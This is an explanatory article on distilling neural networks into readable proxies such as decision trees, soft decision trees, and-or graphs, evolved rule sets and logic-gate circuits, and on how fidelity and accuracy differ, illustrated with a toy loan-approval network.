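# Distilling a neural network into a decision tree or an and-or graph, and reading the rules

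## What it means to turn a neural network into if-then rules

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody writes down the rules that result. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how such models learn, but not what they learn.

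One way to understand a neural network is to build a second model that a person can read and whose outputs match the network's. This model, called a *proxy*, may be a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a sequence of tests, a list of if-then rules, or an and-or graph, which is a diagram of conditions and alternatives. The idea is about thirty years old. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) argued that people usually cannot understand the representations a network learns, so they grew a decision tree by querying a trained network. More recently, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, use simulated evolution to turn networks into concise sets of logical rules.

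### The network as a function

From the outside, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (the pixels of a photograph, the entries on a form) and returns another list. In a classifier, the output is one score per class, and a final step, the softmax, usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that the knowledge in a trained model is this mapping from inputs to outputs rather than the particular weights. If they are right, a model of a different form can hold the same knowledge.

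A *pretrained* network is one that was trained before the work at hand began, usually on a large general dataset. For example, in *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2017) started their object detector from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

A toy example makes the later definitions easier to check. Suppose a small network takes three yes-or-no inputs about a loan applicant: whether they have a steady income (A), a clean record (B), and collateral (C). Its score is 3 if C holds or if A and B both hold, and 0 otherwise. Applicants who score 3 get the loan. Five of the eight possible kinds of applicant succeed, namely the four with collateral and the one with a steady income and a clean record but no collateral. We know this rule because we made up the network, whereas with a real network we can compute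 the score for any input but have to look for the rule.

### Why the units do not read as reasons

A neural network has layers of hidden units between its input and output, and each unit computes a number from the units before it. We could try to explain the network by working out what each unit stands for. If one unit stood for "has collateral" and another for "income and record both in order", we would have little left to explain.

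Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, explain why interpreting a network unit by unit rarely works. One can see what activates a unit in the first hidden layer, because the inputs feed it directly, and what a unit in the last hidden layer does to the output. For the units in between, it is hard to describe either in meaningful terms. The representation is also *distributed*, meaning that the units in a layer act jointly on the next layer, so the effect of any one unit depends on what all the others are doing. A network can also reach reliable decisions by adding up a very large number of weak statistical regularities. Some of these are accidents of the training sample, and nothing inside the network distinguishes them from the rest.

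*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a *polysemantic* neuron as one that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. One possible cause is superposition. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a layer with n dimensions may represent many more than n features, in which case there are too few units for each feature to have its own. Polysemantic units also occur in models with spare capacity, so a shortage of units is not the only cause.

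Frosst and Hinton concluded that it would be wise to give up on trying to understand a network's classifications through its individual hidden units. That seems too pessimistic as a general conclusion. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who found single neurons in language networks that track quotation marks, brackets or line length, and others who by mid-2024 were extracting readable features from models with billions of parameters. But a list of features is not yet a rule that explains why an applicant was rejected.

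### Distillation and soft targets

*Distillation* trains a proxy to imitate the network without examining its units. One runs the network on a set of inputs and trains the proxy on the outputs, either instead of the true labels or alongside them. The inputs don't need labels of their own because the network supplies them, and Kodavanti and colleagues report that their version works even without the network's original training data. The proxy learns the network's mapping from inputs to outputs. Frosst and Hinton state that their tree imitates this mapping but "works in a completely different way".

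The network's outputs carry more information than the labels do. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier will hardly ever take for a garbage truck, though that mistake is still many times more probable than taking it for a carrot. Put invented numbers on this, and let the network's scores for car, garbage truck and carrot be 9, 3 and −2. The softmax turns a score z for class i into the probability

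q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all classes and T, the temperature, is normally 1. The possible training targets for this one photograph are then:

| Target | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target (the true label) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft target, T = 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 |
| Soft target, T = 5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Under the *hard target*, truck and carrot are equally wrong, but the *soft target*, which is the network's full set of class probabilities, gives truck about 150 times the probability of carrot. At a temperature of T = 1, both probabilities are so small that they barely influence training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature until the small probabilities have an effect. They use the same high temperature while training the student (the model that learns from the network) and set it back to 1 afterwards.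 Adding the true labels with a small weight improved the results further.

Their experiments on handwritten digits show how much information the small probabilities carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. The smaller one made only 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted one number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set despite having trained on none. It can only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits. That student was a neural network, though, and a readable model has less capacity to capture such detail. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) applies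 soft targets to readable models in a setting close to the loan example.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Two numbers describe how good a proxy is. *Fidelity* is how closely the proxy's output matches the network's on a stated set of inputs, and *accuracy* is how closely it matches the true labels. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) computes fidelity in the usual way, as the share of 20,000 held-out cases on which the tree and the network give the same answer.

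The loan network shows how much fidelity and accuracy can differ. Suppose that applicants repay their loans exactly when they have both a steady income and a clean record, whatever their collateral, and that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The network is then right about five of the eight kinds, so a tree that copies it perfectly has 100% fidelity but only 62.5% accuracy. A tree that approves exactly the applicants with both a steady income and a clean record has 100% accuracy but only 62.5% fidelity, so it makes better lending decisions but describes the network less well.

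In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) trained neural networks to tell whether a fifth-degree polynomial has one, three or five real roots, then trained decision trees on the networks' predictions. On unseen polynomials, the trees matched the networks 98.9% of the time, copying their mistakes as well as their correct answers. Balanced accuracy, which gives each of the three classes equal weight, was 84.6% for the trees and 87.0% for the networks.

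*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case. It distilled a policy, a network that picks an action in each state of a task, into a tree. The task was to keep a simulated power grid running, which has no true labels, so success at the task takes the place of accuracy. The tree picked the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states, yet it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trial episodes, compared with 37 for the network. The tree probably did better because the network was only partly trained and chose its actions with some randomness, which the tree did not inherit. Fidelity and accuracy also don't have to improve together. In one experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), adding artificial images to the distillation data raised the student's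 fidelity but lowered its accuracy on test images.

The definition says "on a stated set of inputs" because fidelity depends on which inputs are used. A proxy that approves a loan if and only if there is collateral matches the loan network on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, a fidelity of 87.5% if all are equally common. If half of the bank's customers have a steady income, a clean record and no collateral, the proxy's fidelity on the bank's customers is at most 50%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) therefore distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from exact equivalence on every possible input. The 98.9% and the 78.3% were both measured on a sample. Exact equivalence is possible for some models. An algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer turns a collection of trees into a single tree of the smallest possible size that computes the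 same function, although finding that tree is computationally hard.

### A decision tree as a set of rules

A decision tree starts from a single test, the root. Each outcome leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds an answer. Growing algorithms differ in how they choose the tests, but the reading is the same for all trees whose tests have definite outcomes. A *path* from the root to a leaf is a conjunction, as *ReasonX* (2026) puts it: every condition on the way must hold, so AND joins them. Where several paths end in the same answer, OR joins the paths, a step that *Editable XAI* (2026) spells out when it converts trees into networks. A tree for the loan network that asks about collateral first has four paths:

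- if C, approve;
- if not C, and A, and B, approve;
- if not C, and A, and not B, refuse;
- if not C, and not A, refuse.

Approval is therefore "C, or (not C and A and B)", which is logically equivalent to the network's rule, "C, or (A and B)". The "not C" appears only because the tree tests collateral first, and it does not mean that having collateral counts against approval.

Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's best tree reduces to three short rules based on how often the polynomial's value changes sign from one turning point of its curve to the next. No change means one real root, one change means three, and two or more mean five. A tree's rules can only refer to its inputs, so the tree could find these rules only because the researchers had computed the number of sign changes by hand and supplied it as an input. Trees trained directly on the raw coefficients reached a balanced accuracy of 59.9%,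 compared with 84.3% for networks.

The other limit is size. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 leaves each at a depth of 15 tests, so few people will read every path, even though anyone can read a single one.

### And-or graphs

Judea Pearl used and-or graphs for heuristic search. *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (Zhu and Mumford, 2007) later used them as a grammar for pictures, like the grammars linguists write for sentences. An *AND node* stands for something made of parts, so the grammar rule A → BCD means that A consists of B, C and D together. An *OR node* stands for a choice between alternatives, so B → E | F means that B takes the form of either E or F. The branches end in terminal nodes, which are pieces of the image that the graph does not break down further.

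One example is an and-or graph for a clock. At the top, an AND node combines hands, a frame and numbers. Under "hands", an OR node offers three hands, two or none. Under "numbers", another offers Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or none. These two choices allow nine kinds of clock, even before any choice of frame. The representation is attractive because a few reusable parts can describe many objects. Interpreting a particular picture means choosing one option at each relevant OR node. The result is a *parse graph*, which keeps only the chosen child of each of those OR nodes but all the children of each AND node.

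An AND node in this tradition lists an object's parts and records relations between them, for instance that a clock's hands share a hinge. Zhu and Mumford drew random clocks from a graph that had learned only how often each alternative occurred. These clocks had the right parts in the wrong places, and they came to look like clocks as Zhu and Mumford added relations of position, scale, hinge and containment.

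That graph models images, not a network. Wu and colleagues combined the two by building an and-or graph into an object detector, where each AND node splits a region into two smaller ones and each OR node represents alternative ways of splitting a region. The best parse of a detected object then serves as the explanation for the detection.

The loan network fits the same format. Its graph has an OR node at the top with two children: C, and an AND node over A and B. For an applicant with income and record but no collateral, the graph selects the AND node and its two children. An applicant with all three satisfies both alternatives. A logical "or" allows this, but a switch has to pick one, and methods differ in how their OR nodes handle this case.

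### The whole network or a single input

A proxy can imitate the network on every input it could receive, or only on inputs close to a chosen one. Frosst and Hinton describe the second approach, from the work of Ribeiro and colleagues, which samples inputs near the chosen one, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the outputs. This is easier because a boundary that curves across the whole input space can be almost straight near a single input, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates. Fidelity is then also measured only near that input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures it as the typical gap between the two models' predicted probabilities on 50,000 artificial points within a fixed radius of the input.

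The explanation holds only near the input it was made for. For an applicant who has collateral and nothing else, the rule "approved if and only if there is collateral" stays correct when any one of the three inputs is changed. For an applicant who has everything except collateral, the same rule wrongly predicts a rejection. Frosst and Hinton object that this approach requires a new model for every region of interest.

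Researchers disagree about what rules distilled from a neural network are worth. On the most modest view, the rules predict the network's output and are not meant to describe how the network produces it. Other researchers want rules tied to the network's internal units, so that each node in the tree or graph corresponds to something that can be located inside the network. Looking inside can also help computationally, since *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for distilling networks into trees that relies on the network's structure as well as on queries. Others want to recover the logic of the output by finding which combinations of inputs change the score and writing them as ANDs and ORs, regardless of which units are involved. Some critics think that explaining a network after the fact is second best however it is done, and that the readable model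 should make the decisions itself, with the network at most as its teacher. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* notes that accuracy is the measure to watch on this last view.

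## Trees trained to copy the network's outputs

A decision tree grown from labelled examples runs short of data as it gets deeper, because each test divides the examples between two branches. Even with perfectly even splits, 1,000 examples at the root leave about 31 at each node five levels down, and the algorithm must choose the next test using only those 31. A trained network removes this limit because it can label any input, so the algorithm can generate as many new inputs as necessary that reach a given node.

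The approach also works whatever the network's internal structure, because it only queries the network. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, reviewed earlier methods that wrote rules for individual hidden units. Those methods assumed that each unit is either on or off, but units in trained networks often take values in between. Their rule sets also tended to grow with the number of units, even when the larger network computed nothing more complex. Querying the network avoids both problems. Craven used the same procedure on single networks and on ensembles that combine the answers of twenty networks.

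People who use this approach consider a tree successful if it is small enough to read and predicts the network's outputs on inputs not used to build it.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, first runs every training example through the network and replaces the true label with the network's output, even when that output is wrong. The tree starts as a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf, generates extra inputs for it, chooses a test, and turns the leaf into a node with two children.

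To pick the leaf, it gives each leaf n the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive at this leaf and get the wrong answer there. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.04. A leaf with only 10% of the inputs but 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. This is *best-first* growth. Conventional algorithms finish one branch before they start the next.

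The extra inputs must satisfy the node's constraints, which are the outcomes of all the tests above it. For example, at the loan node for applicants without collateral, C is fixed at "no" and TREPAN draws A and B at random, making each true as often as it is in the training data. For continuous features, it draws from a smoothed version of the values in the training data. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated, before choosing a test, and Craven later raised this to 10,000. A weakness of this procedure is that it draws each feature separately. If a steady income and a clean record usually go together, TREPAN will still generate many applicants who have only one of them. Craven partly fixed this by estimating the features' distributions again at lower nodes, using only the training examples that reach them.

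Each test is an *m-of-n* expression, which holds if at least m of its n conditions hold. TREPAN starts from the single condition that best separates the classes and tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. Starting from A, it can add B to get either 1-of-{A, B}, which means A or B, or 2-of-{A, B}, which means A and B. The tree for the loan network then needs only two tests, C followed by 2-of-{A, B}, whereas a tree with one condition per test needs three.

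These expressions make it harder to generate inputs because an m-of-n test can hold in several ways. In Craven's example, a node accepts only inputs with x₁ above 0.4 that also have x₁ below 0.6, x₂ true, or both. Suppose x₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and x₂ is true half the time. Once x₁ is above 0.4, it is below 0.6 with probability 1/3, while x₂ is true with probability 1/2. TREPAN chooses which of these two conditions to enforce in proportion to their probabilities, so it picks the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. If it picks the second, it sets x₂ to true and draws x₁ from the range 0.4 to 1.

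A leaf stays a leaf if nearly all the inputs that could arrive there probably belong to one class. If the network has given the same answer every time so far, TREPAN needs

z²(1 − ε)/ε

inputs before it accepts the leaf, where ε is the share of exceptions it tolerates and z depends on the confidence required. With 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, this comes to about 52 inputs. The user also sets a maximum number of tests, which was 15 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. They had no illusion that a tree of that size would always be enough, since some networks need a very large tree for high fidelity.

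They tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that mark where copying of a gene starts), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the true labels. The table gives each tree's size as the number of tests, followed by the number of conditions in those tests.

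| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 size | TREPAN size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 17.5 | 11.8 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 11.2 | 9.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 155.0 | 10.0 / 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 20.1 | 11.2 / 20.8 |

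On every task, TREPAN's tree, trained to copy the network, was more accurate than the tree trained on the labels, and the difference was statistically significant on all tasks except promoters. TREPAN's trees also had fewer tests, but they had fewer conditions for a person to read only on protein coding, and they had twice as many on promoters. On promoters, TREPAN's tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was meant to copy.

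Craven chose tasks on which networks beat tree algorithms, so the gains in accuracy don't show how often copying a network helps. His choice was reasonable, since there would be little point in copying a network that is worse than an ordinary tree. His thesis adds two more classification tasks. On one of them, predicting the stress in English words, TREPAN was less accurate than a tree algorithm that used m-of-n tests and learned from the true labels. TREPAN reached 83.9%, the other tree algorithm 85.3%, and the network 87.2%.

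Craven also tested TREPAN with some of its parts switched off. Without generated inputs, fidelity was clearly lower on three of the six tasks and about the same on two, one of which was protein coding, which already had 20,000 real examples. On the sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, fidelity was considerably higher without generated inputs. The features in that task depend on one another, so drawing them separately produced misleading cases. Drawing values uniformly at random, ignoring the training data, lowered fidelity on three tasks, with the largest drop on telephone faults. So although a network can label an unlimited number of inputs, those inputs still need to be realistic.

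The m-of-n tests were often worth including. On promoters, a single m-of-n test gave higher fidelity than much larger trees with one condition per test. Best-first growth gave almost the same fidelity as adding a whole level at a time. Its main benefit is that the user can stop at any size.

Some disagreements between a tree and its network matter more than others. Craven trained a tree with four tests to copy a network that controlled simulated lifts. The tree chose the same action as the network in about 90% of states. In most of the remaining states, the network rated the two possible actions almost equally, so these disagreements probably mattered less than the 10% suggests.

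### The inputs decide which tree comes out

The loan network shows how strongly a tree depends on the inputs used to grow it. At each node, many tree-growing algorithms choose the test that leaves the network's answers least mixed. They commonly measure this with the *Gini impurity*, which for two possible answers is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of applicants at the node whom the network approves. This is the probability that two applicants drawn at random from the node get different answers, so it is 0 when all get the same answer and 0.5 when the network approves half of them.

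Let A and B each be true half the time, let all three inputs be independent, and suppose first that half the applicants have collateral. If the root tests C, everyone with collateral is approved, so that group's impurity is 0. A quarter of the rest have both income and record, so their impurity is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The two groups are equal in size, so the average is 0.188. If the root tests A instead, the network approves 75% of those with a steady income and 50% of those without. The impurities are then 0.375 and 0.5, and their average is 0.438, so C is clearly the better root.

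Now suppose that only 5% of applicants have collateral. Testing C still determines the decision for those applicants, but the other 95% are as mixed as before, so the average impurity is 0.95 × 0.375 = 0.356. Testing A gives 52.5% approval among applicants with a steady income and 5% among those without, with impurities of 0.499 and 0.095 and an average of 0.297. A is now a better root than C, and it ties with B because A and B are interchangeable in the rule.

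| Impurity left after the first test | 50% have collateral | 5% have collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Test C | 0.188 | 0.356 |
| Test A (or B) | 0.438 | 0.297 |

The tree's first test switches between collateral and income when exactly 10% of applicants have collateral. The network is the same throughout, and both trees copy it perfectly if they grow to full size. But the tree that starts with income needs four tests instead of three, because it has to test collateral on two separate branches. Someone who assumed the first test showed the network's most important factor would name collateral at one bank and income at the other.

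The test that lowers impurity most can also give lower fidelity than another test. Suppose 5% of applicants have collateral and the tree must stop after one test. A tree that approves everyone with a steady income agrees with the network on 73.75% of applicants, while one that approves everyone with collateral agrees on 76.25%. The algorithm still chooses steady income because it leaves a better starting point for further tests, even though this tree can't include any.

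### Sampling where the tree needs data

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate inputs in a way that avoids some of TREPAN's problems. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The features are independent within each cluster, but the clusters have different centres, so the mixture can capture some of the dependence between features.

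The tests above a node set a lower and an upper limit for each feature, which together form a box. The algorithm picks a cluster with probability proportional to how much of it lies inside the box, then draws each feature from the part of that cluster's bell curve between the limits. Every input drawn this way reaches the node. An older method, the "born-again" trees of Breiman and Shang, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that fall outside the box. At a node that receives one input in a thousand, it discards about 999 of every 1,000 draws.

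With these inputs, Bastani and colleagues choose the test that most reduces

H(N) = Pr(N) × (1 − Σ Pr(y | N)²),

where N is a node, Pr(N) is the probability that an input arrives there, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. With two answers, the bracket equals 2p(1 − p), so this is the loan calculation with each node weighted by how many inputs it receives. They expand the leaf that offers the largest reduction.

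They also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one the same procedure would grow from infinite data. With enough samples, the two trees agree on nearly all inputs with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. This does not guarantee agreement with the network, because a tree of limited size may be unable to copy the network however much data it gets. The theorem also assumes that no two tests are exactly tied for best, which Bastani and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice. The second loan case breaks this assumption, so chance decides whether A or B becomes the root.

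To see how quickly the trees converge as the sample grows, they extracted ten trees from one model and counted how many of the corresponding nodes were identical. With 2,000 samples, 52% matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, 67% matched, compared with 25%.

The gains in fidelity were consistent but often small. Their method had higher fidelity than CART, another standard tree algorithm, on all twelve problems they list. Three of these involved neural networks that classified medical data. For those three, they measured fidelity with the F₁ score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. Their method scored 0.956 against CART's 0.949 for breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 for skin diseases and 0.842 against 0.820 for prostate cancer.

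Their diabetes example best shows the use of such a tree. The model was a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote), which is about as hard to read as a network, and it predicted diabetes risk from patients' records. The extracted tree classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician confirmed that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes and suggested that these patients had seen a doctor in the past year, who may have given them advice that lowered their risk. Bastani and colleagues then checked the forest and the data and found the effect in both. A hospital that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it. None of the features involved was among the forest's 40 most influential by a standard measure, so a ranking of features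 would not have revealed the problem.

I find this more convincing than their general claim that a high-fidelity tree mirrors the model's computation. The two full-sized loan trees both have perfect fidelity, but they carry out different tests in a different order, so they cannot both mirror the steps by which the network computes its answer. In the diabetes case, they used the tree to find a pattern of behaviour and then checked that pattern in the forest itself, so they did not have to assume that the tree worked like the forest.

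### Soft decision trees

TREPAN and the algorithm from Bastani and colleagues use only the network's final answer for each input. Frosst and Hinton use the probabilities the network assigns to the possible answers. They chose a kind of tree that can learn from these probabilities by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment used to train networks.

In a *soft decision tree*, an input does not simply go left or right. Each inner node i has a list of weights **w**ᵢ, called a filter, with one weight for each input variable, and a number bᵢ, the bias. It sends an input **x** to the right with probability

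pᵢ(**x**) = σ(β(**x**·**w**ᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A large factor β pushes the node's probabilities towards 0 or 1.

A single soft node can copy the loan network's decisions if A and B each have a weight of 1, C has a weight of 2, and the bias is −1.5. The sum is then at least 0.5 for every applicant the network approves and at most −0.5 for everyone else. With β = 10, the node sends approved applicants right with a probability of at least 99.3% and the others with a probability of at most 0.7%. This tree is smaller than any ordinary tree for the network, but its one test is a weighted sum, which is harder to put into words than "has collateral".

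Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class, whatever the input, which is why Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots". The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, so an input that goes right with probability 0.9 and then right again with probability 0.8 reaches the leaf at the end of that path with probability 0.72.

Training adjusts all filters, biases and leaves together, in a tree whose size is fixed in advance. For one input, the loss to be minimised is

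L(**x**) = −Σ P^ℓ(**x**) Σ Tₖ log Qₖ^ℓ,

where the outer sum runs over the leaves ℓ and the inner one over the classes k. P^ℓ(**x**) is the probability of arriving at leaf ℓ, Qₖ^ℓ is the probability that the leaf gives to class k, and Tₖ is the target probability. A leaf adds much to the loss if the input is likely to arrive there and the leaf's probabilities are far from the target. (Frosst and Hinton's printed formula puts another logarithm around the whole sum, but that logarithm would be undefined, and their explanation in words matches the version without it.)

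Left to itself, this training often got stuck with nodes that sent almost everything to one side. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for unbalanced splits. Let αᵢ be the average share of inputs that node i sends right, counting each input by its probability of arriving at the node. The penalty is

−λ Σ [0.5 log αᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − αᵢ)],

summed over the inner nodes, with λ setting its strength. For an even split, the expression for one node is 0.69. For a 90/10 split it is 1.20, and for a 99/1 split 2.31.

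An even split is a sensible goal near the root but less so further down, where a node may have to separate two classes of very different size. Frosst and Hinton got better results when they halved the penalty with each level, making it proportional to 2⁻ᵈ at depth d. Because few inputs in each training batch reach the lower nodes, they also averaged α over a longer stretch of training at deeper nodes.

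The tree can predict by averaging all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities, or by using only the leaf with the most probable path. Averaging was slightly more accurate, but it makes every prediction depend on every filter in the tree. Frosst and Hinton used the most probable path so that the explanation consists only of the filters on that path. In a tree of depth 8, that is 8 of the 255 filters, though a filter for images is itself a picture that someone has to interpret.

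They tested the trees on MNIST (handwritten digits), Connect4 (predicting a game's outcome from a board position) and Letter (recognising capital letters from a few numerical measurements). The trees had a depth of 8 on the first two tasks and 9 on Letter.

| Task | Network accuracy | Soft tree, true labels | Soft tree, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect4 | not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% |
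| Letter | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 78.0% | 81.0% |

Soft targets raised the tree's accuracy by two to three percentage points on all three tasks. This closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth of the gap on Letter.

Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the accuracies put limits on it. The tree and the network agree when both are right and disagree when only one is. On MNIST, the network is wrong on 0.79% of the test images and the tree on 3.24%, so they disagree on at least 2.45% and at most 4.03%, and fidelity lies between 96.0% and 97.5%. On Letter, the same calculation gives between 76.9% and 85.1%, so the tree's answer differs from the networks' in at least one case out of seven.

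### Why soft targets help

Soft targets help partly because of how the leaves are fitted. For a given set of filters, the loss is lowest when a leaf's probabilities equal the average target of the inputs that reach it, weighted by their path probabilities. Suppose five images reach a leaf with equal weight. With true labels, each class can only get a probability of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and one unusual image shifts the result by 20 points. With soft targets, each image contributes a probability for every class, so five images give a much finer estimate. This matters most low in the tree, where data is scarce.

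Training on the network's outputs also improves the filters, because a node that has to separate 3s from 8s learns more from a target that reflects how much a particular 3 looks like an 8 than from the label alone.

A network can also smooth out errors in the labels. If one applicant in the bank's records has the wrong label, a tree grown from the records may add a branch just for that applicant. A network that has learned the general pattern will often give the applicant the answer that fits the pattern, and a tree trained on that answer does not need the extra branch. Because this benefit does not depend on probabilities, it may also explain part of TREPAN's advantage over C4.5. However, the network must be right more often than the labels, and if it has memorised the errors, it will pass them on to the tree.

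Frosst and Hinton trained their tree on targets that combined the network's probabilities with the true labels. This was sensible because they wanted an accurate tree to use in place of the network. If the goal is to describe the network, the true labels are unhelpful because they pull the tree away from the network's outputs exactly where the network is wrong.

### Evolved rule sets and logic networks

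Recent work applies the same idea to other readable models. In NeuroRule, Kodavanti and colleagues evolve sets of if-then rules. Each rule joins several conditions with AND, and each condition compares an input variable with a threshold or with another variable. Every rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to the total for its class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. If no rule applies, a default rule determines the class. Several rules for different classes can therefore apply to the same input, whereas an input follows only one path through an ordinary tree.

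The search begins with 100 rule sets and runs for 200 generations. In each generation, the algorithm recombines the better rule sets and makes random changes, such as shifting a threshold or deleting a rule. A rule set's score is its fidelity, the share of inputs in the search data on which it matches the network. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. It keeps a rule set only if no other is better on one of these two goals and at least as good on the other.

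Kodavanti and colleagues tested both versions on three sets of medical data, using small networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They trained the networks on patients with typical values and kept those with extreme values for a separate test. The table gives averages over ten runs in which the typical patients were the middle 80% of the data.

| Data | Conditions, matching only | Conditions, matching and size | Network accuracy | Rules, matching only | Rules, matching and size |
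|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 88.8% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 74.9% | 72.0% | 72.4% |

Rewarding small size cut the number of conditions by about 95%, from 130 to seven, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is the most useful result in the paper, because it turned a set of conditions that few people would read into one that almost anyone can.

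The benefit of using the network is less clear. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly from the true labels. The rules copied from the network were more accurate than these on typical patients in seven of nine comparisons when matching the target outputs was the only goal, but in only four of nine when short rules were also preferred. Preferring short rules may already prevent the overfitting that the network would otherwise help to avoid.

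When Kodavanti and colleagues drew random values from each variable's range instead of using the original training data, the resulting rules were less accurate on typical patients in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. This agrees with what Craven found about uniform sampling. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that many of the random inputs fell in regions where the network had seen little data, and that the rules copied the network's unreliable answers there.

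The search maximises fidelity to the network, but the published scores measure accuracy on the true labels. On patients with extreme values, the short rules were often more accurate than the network. In the breast cancer data with the 80% split, for example, the rules scored 92.5% and the network 75.9%. This helps anyone who wants to use the rules for diagnosis, but it also means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 16.6% of those patients, so the rules are a poor guide to how the network classifies unusual cases.

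In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) distil networks into circuits of logic gates. The first layer uses learned thresholds to turn the inputs into yes-or-no conditions. In the following layers, each gate combines two signals with an operation such as AND or OR. The last layer counts how many of the gates assigned to each class are on, and the circuit predicts the class with the highest count. The loan network would need two gates, one for "A and B" and one that combines the result with C using OR.

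Gates are hard to train because gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. During training, each gate is therefore a weighted blend of several operations with a weighted choice of inputs, and only afterwards does the algorithm settle on one operation and two inputs. Training alternates between improving the operations and improving the connections. The signal that guides it gets weaker with every layer, and Suh and Jha expect soft targets to help because they supply a richer signal at the output, where it starts. Their loss is

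αT² KL(pᵗ ‖ pˢ) + (1 − α) CE,

where pᵗ and pˢ are the probabilities of the teacher network and the circuit at temperature T, KL measures how far the second are from the first, CE is the usual loss on the true labels, and α sets the balance between the two. The factor T² keeps the first part from fading as the temperature rises.

Suh and Jha compared four variants of the method with ordinary training on 20 tabular data sets, using balanced accuracy. The best variant beat ordinary training on 17 of them, and on data about liver disease it raised the score from 59.4% to 74.9%. However, the best of the four was picked after the results were known, and some variants would come out ahead by luck. Their main variant, which searches for α, T and the design of the circuit together, did better than ordinary training on ten data sets, worse on eight and equally well on two. On this evidence, soft targets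 sometimes help a great deal, but not reliably.

With the main variant, the median circuit needed 110 operations per prediction, compared with 124 after ordinary training and at least 11,800 for any of the teacher networks. One circuit, trained to recognise hepatitis C, used only four of the twelve features. Suh and Jha trace its answer for one patient back to conditions on three blood values. Each condition is easy to read, but the answer was decided by a count of eight for "disease" to seven for "healthy".

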